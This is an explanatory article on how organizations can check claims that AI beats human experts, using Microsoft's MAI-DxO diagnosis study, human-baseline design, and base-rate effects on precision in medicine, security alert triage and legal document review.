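# How organizations validate claims that AI outperforms human experts at a task

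## What the claim says and how accuracy is measured

An outperformance claim is a statement that an AI system does a task better than human experts, by a stated measure on stated cases. Software companies and researchers make such claims about diagnosing patients, reviewing contracts and finding security flaws in code. Hospitals, law firms and security teams have to decide whether to act on them. To validate a claim, they need to work out exactly what the test compared and whether the result would hold where they plan to use the system.

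In a well-known example from June 2025, King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. In October 2026, the journal Science published a later version of the research. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* reported that the system in this version was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. MAI-DxO had scored about as well as before, but the doctors, who could look things up this time, had done much better.

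### The seven parts of a claim

A claim that AI outperforms human experts at a task has seven parts, which a reader can usually find in the methods section. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) gives all seven for the 2025 result.

| Part | Microsoft's 2025 study |
|---|---|
| The system and its settings | MAI-DxO running on OpenAI's o3 model, in its most accurate configuration |
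| The task | Start from a summary of two or three sentences, ask questions, order tests, commit to one final diagnosis |
| The experts | 21 generalist physicians practising in the US or UK, with a median of 12 years' experience |
| Their working conditions | A text-chat window with no time limit; no search engines, language models or other online medical sources |
| The cases | 304 published teaching cases for the AI; only the 56 most recent of them for the physicians |
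| The reference standard (the answers treated as correct) | The diagnosis printed in the journal |
| The measure | Share of answers that a language model graded 4 or 5 out of 5 against that diagnosis; the cost of the tests ordered came second |

The human baseline is the measured performance, under their working conditions, of the experts the AI is compared with.

Changing one row changes the claim, and sometimes the winner. Working conditions are the clearest example. In the 2025 version, physicians were barred from using reference materials and averaged 19.9%, while MAI-DxO reached 85.5%. *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (ICT&health, 2026) reported that in the 2026 version, the system scored 83.2% on the journal cases and doctors with reference materials scored 36.1%. Other things may have changed between the two versions, so the reference materials may not account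 for the whole rise. Nori and colleagues imposed the original ban because the journal's cases are online, and a doctor with a search engine might have found the answer. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy objected in *AI vs doctors* (2025) that textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues are core resources of modern medical practice. Both points seem right. The ban protected the test from leaked answers, but it also meant that doctors were tested under conditions unlike their normal practice.

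Whether AI outperforms experts also depends on which experts it is compared with. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) describes a study in which an AI model diagnosed skin cancer better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists. A headline about that study could defensibly say that AI outperformed doctors or the reverse.

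A claim that AI outperforms experts also needs to specify the task. In diagnosis, for example, a doctor first draws up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and later settles on one. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covered a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who found that language models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at drawing up the list. Accuracy on the final diagnosis would therefore be a poor guide for a hospital that wants help early in a work-up.

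A developer can report one setting of a system on one measure and a different setting on the next, so readers need to consider the setting and the measure together. MAI-DxO has five variants. The one that scored 85.5% spent an average of $7,184 per case on tests and visits, while the physicians spent $2,963. A cheaper configuration spent about $2,400 and scored 79.9%. In their announcement, King and Nori report the 85% figure and then add that the system reaches the right diagnosis more cost-effectively than physicians. A quick reader could easily conclude that the most accurate setting was also cheaper per case, when it cost more than twice as much. That setting is more cost-effective if average cost is divided by the share of correct answers, which gives roughly $8,400 per correct diagnosis, compared with $14,900 for the physicians. But a buyer with a fixed testing budget may care more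 about cost per patient.

The o3 model scored 78.6% with a plain prompt, so most of the system's lead over the physicians came from a model that anyone could pay to use. Microsoft's orchestration mainly reduced costs.

The AI's headline score covers all 304 cases, while the physicians' score covers only 56. This difference slightly hurt the AI, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. For the Science version, the researchers added 325 emergency department records. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on these and the doctors 46.8%, according to ICT&health, so changing the cases narrowed the gap from 47 percentage points to about 34.

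The last two rows are less visible but can also change the scores. If the researchers had counted only a grade of 5 as correct, no score could have risen and most would probably have fallen. There is no reason to expect the same drop for the AI and the human experts.

*Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* (2024), a comment in the *Nature*-family journal npj Digital Medicine, argues that many such claims lack specificity, context and empirical grounding. Filling in the seven rows is a quick way to find out whether a claim has the first two, and if a row stays empty, nobody can check the claim yet.

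### Counting right and wrong answers

Every patient in the journal cases had something seriously wrong. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives, the cases in which a system finds a disease in someone who doesn't have it. A single percentage of correct answers doesn't reveal this omission. To measure both kinds of error, a test must include healthy people and count false positives separately from missed diseases.

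In an invented example, a hospital tests an AI system on 200 scans, half from patients who have a certain disease (the positive cases) and half from patients who don't (the negative cases). The AI flags the scans it rates as diseased, and so does a group of experts, treated here as one average reader. The arithmetic would be the same for 200 contracts, half with a forbidden clause, or 200 pieces of code, half with a flaw.

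| | AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (diseased and flagged) | 90 | 80 |
| False negatives (diseased and missed) | 10 | 20 |
| True negatives (healthy and left alone) | 90 | 95 |
| False positives (healthy but flagged) | 10 | 5 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 94% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the reader flags, which is 80 out of 100 for the experts. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the reader leaves unflagged, which is 95 out of 100 for the experts. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. The experts flagged 85 scans, of which 80 were positive, so their positive predictive value is 94%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the reader gets right, which is 175 out of 200 for the experts and 180 out of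 200 for the AI.

A press office would correctly report that the AI wins, 90% to 87.5%, but the experts lead on specificity and positive predictive value. The AI finds ten diseased patients whom the experts would miss and also raises five more false alarms. Whether that makes the AI preferable depends on the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm, which need to be weighed when deciding whether to deploy it.

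Accuracy hides the trade because it counts both errors as equally bad. It also depends on the mix of cases:

accuracy = (base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × specificity)

The base rate is the share of cases that are positive. Here it is one half, so accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In ordinary work the base rate is often far lower, so accuracy depends mostly on specificity, and the experts can be more accurate than the AI even if neither reads any scan differently.

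The AI's 90% and 90% may also depend on a threshold that somebody chose. Many such systems give each scan a score, and scans that score above the threshold, called the operating point, are flagged. Lowering it catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. Experts have operating points too, in a sense, although nobody chose them. A nervous radiologist flags more scans than a relaxed one. An AI can therefore look better than the experts at telling diseased scans from healthy ones when it only has a lower threshold for flagging them.

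We can estimate how much of the AI's lead could come from this by assuming, as textbooks often do, that the scores of diseased and healthy patients follow bell curves of the same width. For a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the peaks of the two curves are 2.56 standard deviations apart (1.28 on each side of the threshold). Raising the threshold to match the experts' 95% specificity puts it 1.64 standard deviations above the healthy peak and 0.92 below the diseased peak. The system then finds about 82% of diseased patients, compared with the experts' 80%. On this assumption, the AI's lead shrinks from ten patients per 100 with the disease to about two when both have the same false alarm rate.

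Real scores won't follow the curves exactly, but anyone who has them can easily calculate the system's sensitivity at the experts' specificity. An organization can ask the vendor for this figure, and a vendor that has reported only one operating point should be able to produce it in an afternoon.

### Who makes the claim and who can see the data

Holding the scores is the difficulty, since the people who most need to check a claim usually don't have them.

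Developers see more of an evaluation than anyone else. In the 2025 study, Microsoft's staff built the system, turned the journal cases into a test, recruited the physicians and wrote the paper. They knew every configuration they had tried, including any they dropped. They hid the 56 newest cases from the development team until the methods were final, to guard against tuning the system to the test. That is good practice, but outsiders mostly have to trust that it was followed.

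Academic teams have access to different information. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported on a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on diagnosis and care decisions. Such a team has the patient records and the doctors' answers, but it generally can't inspect the data the company used to train the model. Vendors of finished products may know a good deal about how those products perform at their customers' sites, but the next customer often receives only a summary figure.

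By then the press may also have reported the claim. *The AI doctor will see you now*, a study of coverage in The Wall Street Journal, The Daily Telegraph and The Guardian up to 2019, found that these newspapers tended to present AI systems as outperforming human expertise.

Among those who check the claims, a regulator can demand documents that the public never sees, but it works largely from what the applicant submits. An outside evaluator sees what the developer agrees to show. Forecasters, who use these results to estimate how fast AI is advancing, have little beyond the public record. Buyers start with that record and the sales material, but they also have their own past cases, which the developer lacks. A hospital or law firm that runs a system on a few hundred of those cases may learn more than it would from the sales material.

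Anyone relying on the public record needs developers to report how they compared AI with people. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, developers should state how many people took part in a human baseline, how they recruited them, and what qualifications and resources those people had. They should also report any differences between the AI's test and the people's test, or explain why there was no human baseline. Little in that list is specific to chemistry or biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' model reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

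### Better on a test, better at work, better with people

Even a fully documented claim can be about the wrong thing. "The AI is better than doctors" may mean that it scored higher on a test, that it does better in daily work on cases as they come in, or that results improve when people use it. Each of these needs its own evidence, but readers easily assume that a higher test score means better results when people use the AI.

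The Boston study used records of real emergency patients whom the hospital had already treated. The researchers graded the model's diagnoses at three moments, from triage to admission. Because the cases were real, the news headline described the study as a real-world test. Real records make for a more convincing test than teaching puzzles do, but clinicians had already decided what to ask and what to write down, and no patient's care depended on the model's answer. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians from epocrates, advised treating such models as adjuncts until there is prospective validation, which means testing on new patients as they arrive.

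According to KSL, Microsoft's researchers will next work with Beth Israel to test how well the company's system sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms. Those patients' cases won't be neatly summarized in advance, and many will have nothing rare or even serious, so the test should start to show false alarms that the journal cases could not reveal.

The third claim also depends on a person, who may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reported on a clinical trial of certified diagnostic software that saved doctors time but didn't make their diagnoses more accurate. It's a brief secondary report and shouldn't be given much weight, but it illustrates the difference between saving time and improving accuracy. The software's seller could fairly advertise the time saved, but a hospital that bought it to reduce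 misdiagnosis would be disappointed. Even a gain in accuracy wouldn't have shown that patients got better, which is the result they want.

Medicine has separate reporting guidelines for these later stages. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of AI in treating head and neck cancer, lists DECIDE-AI for early use with patients, SPIRIT-AI for trial plans and CONSORT-AI for trial results, and distinguishes these from the rules for reporting how well a model predicts. CONSORT-AI covers the skills users need, how they interact with the system and the analysis of its errors. The review also recommends recording how clinicians review, override or act on a model's advice from the start, before its predictions have been shown to be accurate.

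## Choosing the human experts and their working conditions

Researchers largely determine how hard the human score will be to beat when they choose whom to recruit, how much time to allow and what participants may look up. A choice that suits one claim can be useless for another. For example, if a test compares an AI system with generalists working from memory, a hospital can't use the result to judge whether the system would outperform its own specialists.

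In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, which developers and researchers often call "super-human". They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference between people and AI reliably. Drawing on the literature about measurement and AI evaluation, they recommended how to design, run and report a baseline. They turned these recommendations into a checklist, which they used to find the shortcomings in the 115 studies. Researchers can also use the checklist while planning a study, when they can still recruit different people.

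### How Microsoft's test worked

In Microsoft's diagnostic study, the AI and the physicians at least took the same test through the same channel. Nori and colleagues built this interactive test, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, from 304 consecutive cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2017 and 2025.

Each player, human or AI, puts questions and test orders to a language model called the Gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini), which has the full case file, including the diagnosis. The Gatekeeper gives out a finding only when the player asks for it, turns down vague requests and doesn't interpret results. In pilot runs, both physicians and models often asked for test results that the published cases didn't include. At first the Gatekeeper replied that these were not available, but players could infer from this that they had left the path the original doctors took. The researchers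 therefore had the Gatekeeper make up plausible results that fitted the rest of the case. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic and agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis.

A second model, o3, is the adjudicator. It compares the player's diagnosis with the journal's and grades it from 1 to 5 on a rubric that physicians wrote. A grade of 4 or higher counts as correct. A 4 means the core disease is right but some secondary detail is missing or slightly off, so treatment would stay largely the same. A 3 means an error that would change the work-up or the prognosis.

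To check these grades, Microsoft's in-house physicians independently graded 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 from the human participants. They disagreed with the model about only five of the 112, and in four of those they thought the model had been too strict. Agreement measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce, was 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the humans'. The lower figure is less worrying than it looks because most of the AI's diagnoses were correct, and two graders who mark nearly everything correct will often agree by chance, which kappa subtracts. AI graders have other weaknesses, and o3 was grading a system that itself ran on o3, but five disagreements can't account for a gap of more than 60 percentage points.

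The benchmark also estimates the cost of each work-up. Consecutive questions count as one $300 visit. A language model translates each test order into a US billing code, and the price comes from a large American health system's 2023 list. This worked for over 98% of the tests, and a language model estimated the prices of the rest. The prices are rough but the same for every participant.

### Generalists and specialists

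Of the 21 physicians in the 2025 study, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the journal's cases cover all of medicine, but they acknowledge that generalists might refer the more complex cases to specialists. The 19.9% therefore measures how often generalists working alone solved the cases, including some they might normally have referred.

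Comparing the system with family doctors is right for some buyers. A remote clinic may have one family doctor and no specialist within reach, and Nori and colleagues say the system might help in remote and under-resourced settings. A teaching hospital would learn much less from this comparison because it has specialists on staff.

But if the researchers had sent each cancer case to an oncologist, they would have given away much of the diagnosis, because someone first has to work out that the patient may have cancer. A fairer test would reproduce the whole diagnostic process, with a generalist who takes each case first and chooses whom to consult.

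The problem mostly goes away in a narrower field. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared AI with 27 intermediate and 15 senior orthopedic physicians on the same 40 cases. Because the study included two levels of seniority, a hospital can see which of its own staff the result applies to. The design may have helped the AI, because the researchers first ran four models on those 40 cases and took one forward as representative. If they chose it for its score, some of its advantage came from luck on those particular cases, and nobody had selected the doctors in the same way.

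Experts may also be the wrong comparison group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That makes sense for placing AI systems on the range of human cognitive abilities. It would not make sense for a law firm, because outperforming the average adult at contract review doesn't show that an AI can match a lawyer.

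### The average, the best and the team

King and Nori compared their system with "a group of experienced physicians" who each worked alone and whose scores were averaged. The system's 85.5%, by contrast, is the score of its best variant. That is more than four times the physicians' average, but only about twice the 41% scored by the best physician. Even that physician did worse than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored 49.3% with a plain prompt.

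The best score in a small group is partly luck. Suppose all 21 physicians had been equally good, each with a 20% chance of solving any case. They attempted about 36 cases each, so their scores would have varied with a standard deviation of about 6.7 percentage points (the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 36), and the luckiest physician would typically have scored about 33%. The actual top score was 41%, so that physician was probably better than the others but would probably score lower on new cases.

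For most purchasing decisions, the average is the better comparison because patients generally see whoever is on duty. The top of the range matters when someone claims that AI has passed the limits of human ability, or when an organization can send its hardest cases to its best person. Burnell and colleagues suggest reporting what percentage of people the system outperforms. They treat the 99th percentile as a demanding standard. They note that beating the single best person would be a somewhat stronger test, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. A sample of 21 people is too small to measure the 99th percentile. *STREAM (ChemBio)* treats the mean as the default and says developers should briefly justify using another summary of the human results if it also differs from the measure they used for the model.

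These figures are all for physicians working alone, without a second opinion, whereas the AI worked rather like a team. In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the panel's consistency. The most accurate variant runs several of these panels in parallel, and another panel chooses among their answers, which raised accuracy from 81.9% to 85.5%.

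Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with hospital-like teams, and they leave the question open. The later version in Science didn't settle it, because Microsoft again compared the system with individual physicians and not with specialist teams, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

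A team of doctors could score much higher than one doctor working alone. In the Science version, physicians who could use references solved 36.1% of cases. If doctors with that success rate succeeded independently of one another, at least one of three would have the right diagnosis in 74% of cases (1 − 0.639³), and at least one of five in 89%. These estimates are optimistic because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone, and a team also has to recognize the right answer when one member suggests it. Specialists who know different things would do better than several similar generalists. So we can't tell from the published scores whether MAI-DxO would beat a good hospital team.

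Comparing one doctor with a panel of AI doctors may still be fair if the claim is about what a clinic can afford for an ordinary patient. Nori and colleagues put the price of running the model at about 15 cents a case, and consulting five doctors costs far more. The comparison isn't fair if the claim is that AI diagnoses better than doctors do at their best.

### Letting the physicians look things up

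Microsoft's researchers banned outside sources in 2025 partly because of the risk of leaked answers, and partly because some search engines now add AI-written summaries that could hint at the diagnosis. They also wanted to measure the physicians' own ability, without help from AI tools.

Limiting what experts can look up helps isolate their skill. When two doctors with search engines get different scores, the higher scorer may know more medicine or may only be better at searching. A restriction can also isolate the effect of the AI. In the orthopedic study, the physicians diagnosed the 40 cases unaided, then saw the AI's suggestions and diagnosed the same cases again. They could not look anything up between the two rounds, because then it would have been unclear whether the AI or a textbook had changed their minds. The control isn't complete, since a second look may help a doctor even without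 advice.

The argument against barring doctors from reference materials is that hardly any of them work that way, so their scores don't measure how well they perform in practice. The ban is also less even than it sounds, because a language model can draw on the huge amount of written material it was trained on, while a doctor has only what he or she remembers. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. They also recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. If an AI is tested with its tools, it seems hard to justify testing a doctor without textbooks.

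Answers could also have leaked to the AI, since the published cases may have been in its training data. But most of the 56 held-back cases were published after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on these as on the older ones, so memorization probably doesn't explain its score.

The Science version gives physicians' scores both with and without references, so readers can estimate how much the ban on references affected the scores. EconoTimes reports that physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online references.

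| Test | AI | Physicians | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 | 66 |
| 2026, journal cases, no references | 83.2% | 22% | 3.8 | 61 |
| 2026, journal cases, with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 | 47 |
| 2026, emergency department records | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 | 34 |

The physicians' score on the journal cases rose by about 16 points between the two versions. If the physicians with and without references were otherwise comparable, references account for about 14 of those points. The remaining two points and the AI's small drop must come from other differences between the studies. Most of the fall from "four times" to "just over twice" therefore comes from letting the physicians look things up.

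The ratio also makes the change look bigger than it was. Access to references cut the ratio by about two-fifths but narrowed the gap by less than a quarter. When the human score is very low, a modest rise in it lowers the ratio sharply. The ratio has a ceiling, since even a perfect system could be only 2.8 times as accurate as physicians who score 36.1%. A claim that AI is "four times better" therefore implies that the people scored no more than 25%, which gives readers reason to ask why they did so badly.

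A gap of 47 points is still very large. It is good evidence that MAI-DxO beats a generalist working alone on a difficult written case, even when the generalist has a library and a search engine. An unfair ban doesn't explain the whole result, although a critic could reasonably have suspected in 2025 that it did. But the result doesn't extend to specialists or teams, and the study wasn't designed to show whether patients would get better treatment.

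In any study of this kind, it is worth checking what the experts could look up. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune said the physicians used textbooks and the internet under the new conditions, but "the internet" could mean several things. If the physicians could find the journal's own write-ups, their 36.1% score would overstate their ability. If they had to avoid chatbots, it would understate how well the many doctors who now use them at work perform. In Microsoft's planned hospital study, according to EconoTimes, patients will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently. Those physicians should be working in conditions much closer to normal.

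### Time, pay and effort

In a 2025 study of diagnosis, Microsoft's researchers set no time limit per case but asked physicians to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, asking 6.6 questions and ordering 7.2 tests. At 36 cases each, this came to about seven hours of difficult cases. The request gave them a reason to move on when they got stuck, whereas in a hospital they would still have an undiagnosed patient to care for the next day.

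Some evidence suggests that effort mattered. Physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, although the pattern was loose and could also mean that better doctors order more tests. MAI-DxO without a budget limit spent $4,735 per case, compared with the physicians' $2,963. However, extra testing can't explain most of the AI's lead, because a cheaper configuration scored almost as well while spending less than the physicians did.

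How experts are paid also affects their effort. A fee per case rewards speed, while an hourly rate removes that pressure but gives them little incentive to be accurate. A bonus for correct answers probably comes closest to the stakes of real work, though no payment can reproduce the worry of caring for a sick patient. Readers can check the methods section for the payment terms and any instruction about how many cases to finish.

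Evaluators should usually give human experts the time they would have at work, and report speed separately from accuracy. Giving both sides equal time rarely makes sense, because an AI may do in one minute what takes a person an hour. A lawyer who normally has two days for a contract should get two days. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and find weaknesses, should also get their usual time, since a tester with only an afternoon will miss things that a week would turn up.

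### Matching the baseline to the claim

Most disputes about whether a human baseline is fair come from using one baseline to support several different claims.

| Claim | Baseline that fits it |
|---|---|
| The AI has more diagnostic skill than a doctor | Individual doctors without references, and an AI without search |
| The AI does this job better than the people who do it now | Those people, or others like them, with their usual tools and time; average score |
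| The AI does better than referring the case | A generalist who can call on specialists, or a full team |
| The AI exceeds the best human experts | A large sample of leading specialists, with their scores shown individually |
| Our staff will do better with the AI | The same kind of staff, with and without it |

The 2025 Microsoft study fits the first row fairly well, at least for generalists. The Science version comes closer to the second, although few generalists work mainly on the journal's hardest cases. A law firm that wants software for the first reading of contracts also belongs in the second row, so it should test the software against the junior lawyers who do that reading, with their usual templates and deadlines, even if its partners would score higher.

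*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research pays far too little attention to testing people who work with AI. It argues that testing a lone AI against a lone human pushes developers towards systems that replace people, and that it is more useful to ask how much better people do with the AI's help. The AI's score on its own may not predict this. The paper cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make the human-AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict when a highly complex model will be wrong.

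Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone tests, which they accept are necessary for something like a self-driving car, but they worry that researchers treat these tests as sufficient for every question. The obvious objection to their proposal is that researchers would have to recruit people, obtain ethical approval and wait for the results. They suggest screening systems with standalone tests, which take fewer resources, then using simulated users while developers refine how people and the AI work together. Tests with real participants would come last, mainly for systems that are close to deployment.

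## Choosing the cases and the base rate

After choosing the experts, researchers have to find cases for them to read, which is hard when the condition is rare. In North America, there are likely to be three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A hospital that wanted 100 cancer cases from ordinary screening would have to collect nearly 30,000 mammograms and have every expert read them all.

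Researchers usually avoid this by building an enriched test set, in which the condition they are looking for is more common than in ordinary work. The invented test of 200 scans, half of them from diseased patients, is an example. Enrichment greatly reduces the number of scans to read without making the sensitivity estimate less precise, because sensitivity is calculated only from diseased patients. With 100 of them, a measured sensitivity of 90% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, and adding 29,000 healthy patients wouldn't narrow that range.

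Accuracy and positive predictive value both depend on the base rate. Researchers set the base rate in an enriched test, so neither figure can be expected to hold in ordinary work.

### How a lower base rate reverses the ranking

Suppose a share p of N cases is positive. A reader correctly flags p × sensitivity × N of them. The reader also wrongly flags some of the negative cases, (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × N in all. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N and gives:

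positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) ÷ [(p × sensitivity) + ((1 − p) × (1 − specificity))]

In the 200-scan test, the AI had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the experts had 80% and 95%. If both read scans from 10,000 patients, of whom 1% have the disease, the AI would flag 90 of the 100 diseased patients and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so 8.3% of its flags would be right. The experts would flag 80 diseased patients and 495 healthy ones, so 13.9% of theirs would be right.

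| Base rate | AI's accuracy | Experts' accuracy | AI's positive predictive value | Experts' positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 87.5% | 90% | 94% |
| 33.3% | 90% | 90% | 82% | 89% |
| 10% | 90% | 93.5% | 50% | 64% |
| 1% | 90% | 94.85% | 8.3% | 13.9% |

The AI's accuracy is 90% at every base rate because its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The experts' accuracy is 0.95 − 0.15p, where p is the base rate. The two are equally accurate when p is one-third, and the experts are more accurate when it is lower. Accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare conditions because, at a base rate of 1%, a reader who never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate, which is better than both the AI and the experts.

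The calculation is easier with the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate (1 − specificity). The ratio is 9 for the AI and 16 for the experts. Multiplying the odds of disease by this ratio gives the odds that a flagged patient has the disease. At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, so a flag from the AI raises them to 9 to 99 and a flag from the experts raises them to 16 to 99. At every base rate, the experts' flags are more reliable, although the AI finds more of the disease.

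Sensitivity and specificity are the better figures to carry over from a test to one's own work. Sensitivity is measured only on people with the disease and specificity only on people without it, so changing the proportions of the two groups doesn't change either figure.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

The base-rate problem is extreme in computer security because almost everything that happens on a network is harmless. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small installation that logs a million audit records a day. With two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every intrusive record and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000 would produce 20 true alarms and about 10 false ones a day, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If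 the false alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, which still sounds excellent, about 2% would be real.

Detecting more attacks only slightly raises the share of alarms that are real. When Axelsson cut the detection rate from 100% to 70% at the lower false alarm rate, that share fell only from 66% to 58%. He concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. He also expected a security officer to start ignoring the alarms well before 98% of them were false, but he based this on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had tested it in computer security.

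*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists the base-rate fallacy among ten common pitfalls. In its example, a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate raises 100 false alarms for every 99 detections if there are 100 harmless events for every attack. Its review of 30 papers from leading security conferences found the fallacy fully present in 10% of them. In a survey of the papers' authors, 77% of respondents agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security papers, though they may have had a wider literature in mind than these 30. More than half of the 30 also relied, at least in part, on unsuitable performance measures, which can hide the same problem.

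Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, built a system to detect malicious commands. Its models averaged 99.4% accuracy in testing, but on a live stream of commands from client machines, the system produced far more false positives than expected, which Stamp attributed to the base rate.

Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, measured the effect directly by drawing hundreds of test sets from one pool of web pages, with different shares of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. They set each model to catch 90% of the phishing sites and recorded its precision (the usual term for positive predictive value in security and law). The best model's precision was 97.5% when 24% of pages were phishing, 54% at 1% and 8.9% at 0.05%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used without special training, fell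 from 93.5% to 41% to 3.9% at the same three shares. By the formula above, the best model's first two figures both imply a false alarm rate of about 0.75%, so the change in base rate explains the drop between them. Dalton and colleagues note that several earlier phishing detectors were tested on sets that were half phishing, and attribute most of the strong results in this literature to unrealistically high base rates.

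### AI systems that sort security alerts

Many companies now want AI to triage security alerts, which means doing the first sorting. The base rate here is the share of alerts that come from real attacks, and estimates of it vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025) cites empirical studies in which nearly 99% of alerts were false, and industry reports that put the share of false alerts at 40–45%.

Recent tests have used very different shares of positive cases. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, a 2026 study of language models on security alerts, included a set of 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 48 of the 50 attacks and raised no false alarms, but 50 harmless alerts are too few to show how rare its false alarms are. A system with a false alarm rate of almost 6% would raise none on 50 harmless alerts about one time in 20. If only 1% of alerts were real attacks, about six in seven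 of that system's flags would be wrong.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 simulated cases, of which 60% were real incidents. The agent detected 97.1% of the incidents and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. The paper gives human analysts' usual rates as 85–90% and 70–80%, respectively. Those ranges come from operational data rather than the same cases, so they are weak evidence that the agent outperforms analysts. If we take them at face value, the agent detects more incidents, but at a base rate of 1%, only 3.6% of its flags would be real incidents, compared with roughly 3–4% of the analysts'.

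Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, stayed close to the natural mix of alerts in a simulated four-day attack, where 18% of 1,247 alerts were attack-related. They ran five standard ways of organizing an AI investigation on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and all five missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. Their own system, AIDA, missed 3.1% and wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

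| System and source | Share of positives in the test | Precision in the test | Precision at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best phishing model, Dalton and colleagues | 24% | 97.5% | 54% (measured) |
| GPT-5, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | 50% | 100% | Could be as low as about 14% |
| Amazon's agent, Begimher and colleagues | 60% | 84% | 3.6% |
| AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues | 18% | 95% | 45% |

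The last column assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over, but they may not. Running the system on live alerts is the best way to avoid that assumption. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) reports that a system in a real security operations centre cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61% over six months, with a false negative rate of 1.36% over millions of alerts. Other centres would still have to adjust these figures for their own alerts.

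### Relevant documents and risky clauses

The same formula applies to legal review. Suppose a law firm uses an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to find the relevant documents among 100,000 collected for a lawsuit. If 30% are relevant, the AI flags 27,000 relevant documents and 7,000 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 79%. If 1% are relevant, it flags 900 relevant documents and 9,900 irrelevant ones. Lawyers checking the flagged documents would then read 11 irrelevant ones for every relevant one, and could easily conclude that the vendor had misrepresented the software's accuracy, even though its sensitivity and specificity were the same in both cases.

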